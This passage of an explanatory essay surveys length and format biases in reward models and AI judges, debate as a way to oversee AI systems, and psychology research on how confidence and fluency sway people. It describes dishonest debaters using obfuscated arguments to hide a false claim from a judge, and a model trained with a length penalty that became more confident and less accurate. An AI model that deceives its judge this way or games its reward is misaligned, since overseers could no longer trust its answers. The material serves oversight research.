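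These results are weaker evidence about human preferences than they look. Kim and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as human preference data, but GPT-4 produced its ratings, and AI systems made all the later choices. The tiny difference in HH-RLHF, the reward models' higher scores for padded answers and the growing length of Kim and colleagues' answers also come from different datasets, so they don't show a single human preference growing at each step. Singhal and colleagues come closer to showing that, since some of their runs started from human comparisons.

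### Format, and leaderboards that correct for it

Evaluators also like lists, headings and bold text. In Chen and colleagues' data, an answer with one standard deviation more of these features scored 1.93 points higher, about a third of the effect of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger preference when they had an AI model reorganise answers without otherwise changing them. Reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. In the data used to train those reward models, people chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time.

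It is less clear that a preference for formatting is a bias. A numbered list can make a long explanation easier to follow and help readers quickly find the steps they want to check. Format bias is only the part of the preference that goes beyond these benefits. In a dispute, the longer side will often gain more from formatting because a one-line dismissal has nothing to put in a list, though a wrong argument can be formatted in the same way.

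Length and format can also distort the public rankings of AI models. *Does Style Matter?*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a correction introduced in August 2024 by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The correction adds length, lists, headings and bold text to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how strong each model would be if style were equal. Length had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length would raise an answer's share of the vote against an otherwise equal answer from 50% to about 56%, while each of the other features would change it by less than one percentage point. After the correction, some small models such as GPT-4o mini dropped below most of the leading ones.

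An AI judge can be far more sensitive to length. AlpacaEval asks an AI model to compare other models' answers with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues found that the baseline model won 64.3% of the time against its own normal answers when told to be verbose, and 22.9% when told to be concise. They then fitted a model that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, and set that difference to zero, which narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

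These corrections estimate which answer an evaluator would choose if both were equally long, so a model that writes more because its answers contain more information may lose credit for that information too. This may be acceptable in a ranking, since the correction also makes it harder to win by padding. Using the same correction in a reward is riskier because the model then learns from it.

### Why corrections misfire

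Some reward models now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the padded correct answers 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not it is padded.

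None of the five models did. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but often chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

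Here a short wrong text beats a long correct one, but the judge is a reward model and neither text criticises the other. The long answer is also padded. A judge may reasonably prefer a concise correct answer to a padded one, but that doesn't justify preferring a wrong answer to either.

A correction for length can also look successful in a test and still fail. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method for removing the effect of length from rewards. Across a whole collection of questions, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when a reward model chooses between answers to one question, only the correlation within that question matters. Among answers to the same question, the four newer reward models they tested preferred shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the correlation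 was stronger than before. The overall figure hid this because it mixed questions that need long answers with questions that don't.

Lamparth and colleagues also describe a problem they call reward bias substitution. A reward model may give higher scores for length, confidence and agreement with the user. If developers penalise only length, the language model can still raise its score by sounding more confident or agreeing more with the user.

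They showed this by training a small language model with a penalty for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. None of this happened when they trained the model without the penalty. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the answers would have thought the penalty had worked.

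One likely reason is that hedging takes words. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds several tokens and doesn't seem to raise reward model scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models chose it less often, which reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training a model to be brief is therefore likely to remove its hedges first.

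Suppose developers penalise their AI critic for writing long-winded objections. If it responds as Lamparth and colleagues' model did, it will become briefer, more confident and less accurate. Its rebuttals will then look more like dismissals, even if no human evaluator ever preferred a dismissal. The experiment used factual questions, so whether critics would respond in the same way remains untested.

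Testing the reward model more carefully on its own won't solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. Their proof describes four cases in which the same corrected reward model gets identical test scores. In one, training with it works as intended. In the other three, training with it makes another bias worse, lowers the true quality of the answers, or does both. The cases differ only in the language model that training starts from.

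Lamparth and colleagues recommend training with the corrected reward, or at least using it to select answers, and then checking whether the resulting answers have changed in length, confidence or agreement with the user. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that its correction had succeeded by this test. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only after Lamparth and colleagues re-tested their methods. Many of the other corrections may work well, but the published results are not enough to tell.

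### Why a dispute may be different

Preferring the longer answer is often sensible, because a shorter one may leave out something important. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what AI models leave out when told that the user likes short answers. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers fell from 530 words to 152, and their share of critical points fell from 96% to 89%. The cuts were selective, since both models dropped optional details much more heavily, but some critical points were still lost. An evaluator who knows only that one answer is longer therefore has some reason to choose it.

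The same goes for the ice cube dismissal, which leaves out its reasoning. An evaluator who gives credit for length will tend to side with the explanation, which is correct, but its length is a poor reason to choose it.

But most of this evidence comes from people or models rating answers to a question rather than judging a rebuttal. Someone who asks for advice may welcome extra detail, since unneeded detail takes only a little time to read. In a dispute, extra detail also gives the critic more to attack. Once the critic has written "that is wrong", the evaluator may suspect that the long explanation hides a weak point, or may stop reading and take the critic's word for it. λ could then be smaller than in ordinary ratings, or negative. It could also be larger, if a one-line reply to a careful explanation looks lazy. We can't tell which from ratings of single answers, but experiments that lengthen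 one side's arguments in a debate can test it more directly.

Critics can also write at length, and some become more long-winded during training. Someone defending the claim that the water level drops could describe the glass, the ice and the bubble in detail, repeat that the air escapes, and reach 74 words without saying why this would lower the water. If the padded peer reviews are any guide, human evaluators might well rate this above the original one-line dismissal, and the correct explanation would no longer have an advantage in length.

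## The case that truth wins when the dispute is narrowed

Irving and colleagues designed debate so that two AI systems keep narrowing their disagreement until they differ on one small point, and the judge decides only that point. The judge therefore doesn't have to weigh a whole explanation against a much shorter dismissal. If this works, the length of either shouldn't matter much.

Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test. The intuition is that a lie has to fit with everything around it. In a game they built to test this, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a human judge who can't see it has to decide which animal it shows. Each player may reveal one pixel. If the honest player claims that one spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might reply that it is a blade of grass next to a dog. The honest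 player can answer that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. The liar then has to explain those pixels too, and each new lie gives the honest player another pixel they could choose to reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it informally and give no figures.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives figures for a simpler game with an AI judge, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 74.4% of the time when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. When the liar also had to commit in advance to one wrong digit, the honest program won 88.9% of the games, though the judge then had only two digits to choose between. The programs could select pixels but not lie about them, so these results are evidence about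 misleading selection, not false statements.

### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues use a question about where to go on holiday to explain how a dispute narrows. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

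The debaters have not mentioned beaches or the weather in February. The full case for Bali is a tree, in which every claim has possible objections, every objection has possible replies, and so on. A debate follows one path through this tree, and the judge reads only that path, even though four turns give 10,000 possible paths if every statement has ten possible replies.

That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only because Alice wants to win. The passport should therefore be her best objection, and if it fails, her others would probably have failed too. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't judge a professional's opening move but can count the score when two professionals finish a game. One failed objection isn't good evidence about the others if the critic is weak or lazy, so Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be about equally strong.

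Following a single path also requires a rule that a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others go unanswered. Debating competitions lack this rule, and unanswered arguments there count against the team that ignored them, which helps anyone who uses a Gish gallop. Under the one-flaw rule, a speaker who makes 90 claims gives the opponent 90 chances to win. The flaw has to matter, though. "The level stays the same" is very slightly wrong, because a hundredth of a gram of air escapes from the melting ice cube, but a debater shouldn't win by pointing that out.

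### Counting primes by halving

Debaters can use the same idea on questions with too many parts for a judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes in a range. If the range is 1 to 64, which contains 18 primes, Alice might claim that there are 19.

Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. Because the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob says which count is wrong, Alice divides it the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.

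| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 51, 0 for 52 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | |

At each stage, the judge checks that Alice's two numbers add up to the one she gave before, and at the end, whether 51 is prime. The judge never has to count the primes. Bob wins because 51 = 3 × 17 and so isn't prime. If Alice had said 18 and divided it correctly every time, Bob would have had no false count to point to, and the final check would have confirmed her answer whichever number he challenged at each stage.

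Doubling the range adds only one halving, so numbers up to about a billion need 30 halvings. But Bob has a much harder job than the judge, because he had to know how many primes there are from 33 to 64 to tell that the mistake was in that half.

### Twenty steps, five halvings

A 20-step explanation divides in the same way, even when each step depends on the ones before it. The explainer states the result reached after step 10, and the critic must accept or reject it. If the critic rejects it, the alleged mistake must be in steps 1–10, and if the critic accepts it, in steps 11–20. Repeating this shrinks the disputed part from 20 steps to 10, then 5, then at most 3, 2 and 1, so five halvings are always enough.

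Under the earlier model, a judge with a 95% chance of following each step had only a 36% chance of following all 20. When the dispute is narrowed, the judge has to keep track of up to five halvings and follow one step. If the judge has an independent 95% chance of getting each of these six right, the chance of getting all six right is 0.95^6, or 74%. With 1,000 steps and ten halvings, the chance is 57%, while the chance of following all 1,000 steps is practically zero.

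A dismissal does badly under these rules because the critic has to say where the mistake is. The halfway result of the ice cube explanation is that the floating cube displaces 90 cm³ of water. A critic who thinks the level drops because the air escapes can reject this result, but then has to dispute Archimedes' principle or the weight of the ice. A critic who accepts it has to deny either that 90 g of meltwater fills 90 cm³ or that the air weighs almost nothing. The judge can look up any of these facts. A correct rebuttal can still be short, because it only has to name the faulty step, such as "step 13".

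Critics could also try dropping one objection and raising another. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. Because she called it the first, she can't later reject the earlier results that the lemma relies on. A judge who has never heard of a "left adjoint" can still see that something with only one left adjoint can't have two different ones. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and experiments would be needed to show whether people can reliably check steps full of words they don't understand.

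### What the theorem covers

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program. On its own, the program can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check quickly, such as a sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Examples include counting primes and playing perfect Go with a limit on the number of moves.

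The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every operation in a long computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the two inputs to that operation and its output. For a computation with a million operations, this is about 23 bits, 20 for the pointer and three for the values. Bob writes far less than Alice, but he wins only if the operation he points to is wrong.

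The theorem doesn't cover human judges, because it assumes a judge who makes no mistake on the final point. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, since they don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debaters with limited computing power may not know where the lie is in an argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that this caused serious trouble in the OpenAI experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a conclusion that both sides knew was false, and neither side could find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

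Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But anyone who could always tell which could find a factor by repeating the question with new values of X, halving the range about a thousand times. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring such numbers.

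Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But in their physics debates, they found no obvious way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

To make such an argument for a false conclusion F, a debater picks a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, either A or, if A is true, the claim that F follows from it. Someone who is unsure about A can't tell which. Defending both assertions in the same way gives four claims, then eight, and 32 after five rounds. Exactly one of the 32 is false, and each looks 97% likely to be true.

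Halving doesn't help an honest critic who has to guess which half contains the false claim. The debaters still reach a single claim in five choices, but the critic has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the false one. Otherwise, the judge checks a true claim and the liar wins.

Brevity now puts the honest critic at a disadvantage, because one sentence is only enough to say that there is a mistake somewhere. This dismissal is correct, but it gives the judge nothing to check, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long explanation that is true. A judge who trusts such replies will reject correct explanations, while requiring critics to locate the mistake will lead the judge to accept false ones. Checking every step would settle the matter, but it takes as long as the argument does.

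The honest critic has a reason to think the conclusion is false but may not be able to convey it. Barnes told Filan that debate is bad at drawing out rules of thumb that have worked on all the examples a model has seen. The judge can't confirm such a rule without going through the examples. Letting debaters state probabilities helps only a little. In partly written-out honest arguments about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that the two sides' largest disagreement about a final claim was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

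Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. That includes a 20-step explanation, because somebody can check all 20 steps, but not an argument too long for anyone to check completely.

### Making the explainer find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument for it into claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob set too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller claims, which Bob estimates in turn. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the one remaining claim is true.

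Alice gains points if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's verdict determines whether the estimate is wrong. Before that, Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims only have to be consistent with the one he gave for the claim they support. Later rounds are worth more points, so Bob can't gain by lying for several rounds and then switching to the truth. Alice also earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

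Alice might defend a false answer with 20 claims, one of them false, when neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 95% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so Bob is off by only 5 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among 20 smaller claims in the next round, he is off by about a quarter of a point, and she gains almost nothing. Bob has turned "there is a mistake somewhere" from a mere dismissal into probabilities that the rules can score.

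Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice in this game can earn at least a certain minimum against any Bob, provided that she can answer all the claims in her argument and that the argument is stable. They also prove that a dishonest Alice earns almost nothing on average against a suitable Bob, who needs only moderately more computing power than she does. This holds if each round has few claims, because the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with their number. In practice, Alice would therefore have to present her 20 claims a few at a time.

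Stability is the demanding condition. If each claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the argument is ρ-stable when

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

ρ is 20 for a chain of 20 steps that must all be right, because a 5% chance of error at each step can add up to a 100% chance of an error somewhere. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4, however many studies there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in July 2026, after three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

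Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate the difference with published papers. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has a 26% chance of finding a false claim with one random check, and about a 95% chance with ten. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the conclusion, one false claim is enough to remove the majority, and a random check finds it 2% of the time. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, Bob may object that such an argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses even if she is right.

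The number of debates needed to catch a lie grows roughly as ρ^d over d rounds. With two rounds of 99 claims each and ρ equal to 4, that is about 16 debates, compared with 9,801 checks to cover everything. A chain of steps offers no such saving. Halving a 20-step explanation five times, with ρ equal to 2 each time, takes about 32 debates, so it is easier to check all 20 steps. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers can do fundamentally better.

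Both protocols therefore favour the critic when it is unclear who is right. A correct proof with a million steps can lose to the short objection that it is fragile. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes proofs that need every step to be right, and said that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments.

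Explainers may do better with several independent reasons than with one long chain. Brown-Cohen and Irving say a stable argument always exists if there is enough independent evidence. However, the judge has to decide whether the evidence is independent, and nobody knows how many real questions have enough independent evidence.

Training could also fail to produce the behaviour the theorem predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with other AI models in place of the human judge. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the larger ones, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and neither player clearly improved. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from gradient-based training, and don't consider it a refutation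 of the theory. They argue that scale isn't the only problem, though they list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

### What the judge adds to the debate

Even when a debate narrows successfully, a person still has to decide who won, and Irving and colleagues worried about how well people would do this. People are prone to belief bias, judging an argument by whether it fits what they already believe. Debaters also have no reason to argue about anything they agree on. If Alice and Bob both accept Archimedes' principle, neither will defend it, even though a judge who feels sure that escaping air must lower the water may reject it.

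Irving and colleagues expect debate to work once judges are good enough, but they don't know whether people are. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate with AI judges improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. One remedy Irving and colleagues suggest is a majority vote of several judges, which helps if the judges make different mistakes. If eleven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to 25%.

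Some evidence also has to be weighed together, which is difficult when a debate follows a single path. Suppose a conclusion starts at even odds and rests on three independent observations, each three times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Together they raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. If a critic refutes one observation, the odds are still 9 to 1, or 90%, but the critic would win under the one-flaw rule. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Debaters can also summarise all the evidence and argue about the summary. This works when the pieces add up, as the prime counts do, but may not when one piece changes the meaning of another.

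Human judges may also find the one-flaw rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one and side with Bob. This resembles Scott's "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Irving and colleagues think judges may need explicit instructions about the rule, and propose asking judges for their opinion after different statements in the debate. If the last statement still changes the judge's mind, the debaters haven't narrowed the dispute enough, and the result may depend on who spoke last.

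## Do people take ease, confidence and brevity for truth?

Judges who can't follow an argument have to rely on other cues. The claim that short dismissals win depends on these judges favoring the text that is easier to read, sounds more confident and tells the simpler story. Psychologists have tested human judges for each of these tendencies, mostly one at a time and with everyday material such as trivia, stock tips and courtroom testimony.

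### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to read and understand. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) kept the wording the same and varied fluency through the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were easier or harder to see against a white background. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, but not the fainter ones.

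The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports it as d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for a clear statement would then be higher than one for a faint statement about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Other experiments on visual ease that Silva and colleagues list found effects from 0.12 to 1.65, even though the manipulations were similar.

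More recent work casts doubt on whether colour matters. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. In a meta-analysis combining these results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

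The evidence for repetition is stronger. People process a statement more easily when they have met it before, and they tend to rate it as truer. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the literature. After a correction for this, the average effect was 0.37 on a scale almost identical to d. By the same conversion as before, a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

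A short claim is easier to repeat than a long one. In the OpenAI debates, the two sides often ended up restating their best points, and "the air escapes, so the level drops" fits easily into every reply. But repetition has less effect when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they read it, which an evaluator does anyway.

People can also learn to distrust ease. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment by Christian Unkelbach in which participants judged obvious statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", true or false and got feedback on their answers. All the true statements were hard to read and all the false ones were easy. When participants then judged statements they knew nothing about, they were more likely to call the hard-to-read ones true. Silva and colleagues found this lesson harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came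 from the colour of the text. This may be because a fact usually has one true version and many false ones, so people probably do hear the true version more often.

None of these experiments made an argument longer or harder to follow. A long explanation is hard to read for different reasons than pale yellow text, and good writing can remove part of the difficulty. Fluency may give a dismissal some advantage, but experiments with text colour and repeated trivia give little reason to expect a large one.

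### Confidence, and who pays to check

The evidence on confidence is stronger. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other adviser was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct predictions they thought an adviser had made. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

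According to Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, two-thirds of the participants would have preferred to hire the overconfident adviser. A reward model fitted to choices like these would score that adviser ln 2, or about 0.69, above the better adviser.

Confidence can also hurt a witness. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a sure witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. In one of the two experiments that Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft. They found an absolutely sure witness more credible than an uncertain one, but found the uncertain one more credible when the witness had got the time of the thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half.

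The other experiment is closer to a dispute between two AI systems. A confident and an uncertain witness gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and the 103 participants initially found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something unrelated to the accident, what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from similar experiments that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

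In these experiments, the researchers pointed out the mistakes, whereas evaluators of AI answers would usually have to find them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this difference matters. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs, and gave each participant a fictional adviser who was right all five times or wrong all five times. The advisers also differed in how sure they claimed to be. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never did, and some could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they were earning for accurate guesses.

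Sah and colleagues measured persuasion by how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's figure, with 0 for no movement and 1 for complete agreement.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, accurate advisers were clearly more persuasive than inaccurate ones, while the difference between confident and unsure advisers could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, confident advisers were much more persuasive than unsure ones, and accuracy made no difference. For example, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and then heard the adviser say 180 would move to about 178 if the adviser was confident and 168 if not.

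Confidence also discouraged checking. Of the participants who could buy feedback, 53% of those with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Among buyers, confident advisers were no more persuasive than unsure ones. That comparison is less reliable, because people who chose to buy feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Confidence is a better reason to worry about dismissals than anything in the research on fluency. People who compare AI answers rarely learn afterwards which one was right, and checking takes time. An "obviously" in the dismissal may therefore sway them and also make them less inclined to check. But the ice cube explanation is worded just as confidently, so confidence gives the dismissal an edge only if the explainer hedges, as honest explainers often have to.

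Evaluators may be easier to sway when they are short of attention. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared how young children and adults judge informants. Both groups used confidence and accuracy, but only the adults marked down informants whose confidence didn't match their accuracy. The adults got worse at this when they had to do a second task at the same time. Evaluators with a queue of answers to rate may have the same difficulty.

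Careful thinkers may also mistake confidence for expertise. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective people see a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one, but not when the situation seems certain. A physics question with one right answer might well seem certain. Price and Stone's third experiment found tentative evidence that people who enjoy thinking are more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

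### One cause or several

The ice cube dismissal is also a simple story, in which the air escapes and the level drops. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured simplicity by counting causes. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms and chose between one disease that would cause both and two diseases that would each cause one. Other things being equal, they preferred the single disease.

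Preferring the simpler explanation is often sensible. If two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of aliens, only 1% will have both, so a single disease that affects 5% is the more likely explanation. But Lombrozo's participants needed disproportionately strong evidence before they gave up the simpler account. Committing to a simple but unlikely cause could also lead them to overestimate how common it was. They could overcome their preference for one disease when the probabilities unambiguously favoured two.

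In *Evaluating everyday explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2017), however, simplicity did not predict which real-life explanations people thought were good. The explanations came from places such as "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for easy explanations of difficult things. People preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest this may be because people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

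The two findings can be reconciled. The alien's single disease fully explains both symptoms, but "the air escapes" leaves it unclear why escaping air should lower the water. An evaluator who notices this gap has a reason to prefer the longer text, but one who fills it in without noticing, perhaps by thinking there is now less stuff in the glass, may find the dismissal complete.

The number of causes in an explanation is also different from its length. The correct explanation of the ice cube relies almost entirely on one principle, and a critic could easily write three paragraphs about escaping air.

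### How many arguments to give

The weak points in a long explanation may make it less convincing. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) showed this with American drug advertisements in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*. People judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when an advertisement listed both serious and minor ones than when it listed only the serious ones, even though the longer list meant the drug had more side effects.

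This is what would happen if people averaged the strengths of the items instead of adding them up. As an invented example, suppose the main argument about the ice cube has a strength of 9, the remark about the weight of the air 3, and the dismissal 7. The explanation wins if an evaluator adds its two scores to get 12, but loses if the evaluator averages them to get 6. The main argument alone would have won either way, so an explainer might do better to leave out a true and relevant remark.

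Averaging would also hurt a Gish gallop, since a list of 90 claims will include some weak ones. It would hurt a critic who adds petty objections to a good one, too. However, side effects are an unusual kind of argument, because readers of the advertisements were judging how bad a drug sounded, and nobody disputed that the side effects were real.

In *The Debunking Handbook*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2011) warned of an "overkill backfire effect", in which too many counterarguments strengthen the belief they are meant to correct. They thought a simple myth could be more attractive than a complicated correction. Their example was that generating three arguments can reduce a misperception more than generating twelve. But people may take the difficulty of thinking up twelve arguments as a sign that the case is weak, and they don't face that difficulty when they read someone else's arguments.

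In *Refutations of equivocal claims* (2019), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues ran three experiments to test the warning that too many counterarguments can weaken a refutation. Readers who saw four to six counterarguments reduced their belief in a claim as much as, or more than, readers who saw two, provided the counterarguments were at least somewhat relevant. If readers had simply averaged the quality of the arguments, adding middling ones should have weakened the refutation.

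Researchers have found dilution in at least one setting, but they looked for the backfire predicted in the handbook and did not find it. The safest approach for an explainer is probably to cut weak or irrelevant points and not worry much about how many good arguments remain. This won't always be possible, because a critic can force the explainer to answer minor points.

### A label, a sentence or an article

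Experiments on corrections come closer to comparing dismissals with explanations, because some corrections only call a claim false while others give reasons. *The effectiveness of short-format refutational fact-checks* (Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2020) compared a bare "false" label with a refutation of up to 140 characters. The label alone reduced belief in false claims. The refutation did no better than the label after a day, but after a week it had reduced belief more.

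This result only partly supports the idea that reasons beat assertion, because a bare verdict worked at first and its weakness appeared only after a week. An evaluator choosing between two AI answers decides within minutes, well before then. But the labels came from researchers, and participants had little reason to doubt them. An AI system that calls its rival's answer wrong doesn't have the same authority.

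The experiment also shows that a useful reason can be short. "The meltwater fills exactly the space the ice took up below the surface" is 71 characters long, about half the limit.

Longer corrections also seem to work better overall. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), found that detailed corrections were associated with larger reductions in false belief, but also with more of the false belief surviving. The reduction and the surviving part add up to the misinformation's whole effect, so studies with detailed corrections may have tended to use more convincing misinformation. Because the studies differed in many ways, the meta-analysis can't show that adding detail to a given correction would improve it.

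A later meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin (2023) covered misinformation about science. Detailed corrections again fared better, but the average effect of all corrections was only 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.43, which is compatible with no effect. Butler and colleagues disputed this in a comment, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their conclusion in a reply. The dispute is about whether corrections work on average, so it gives no reason to prefer short ones.

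### Long answers from AI systems

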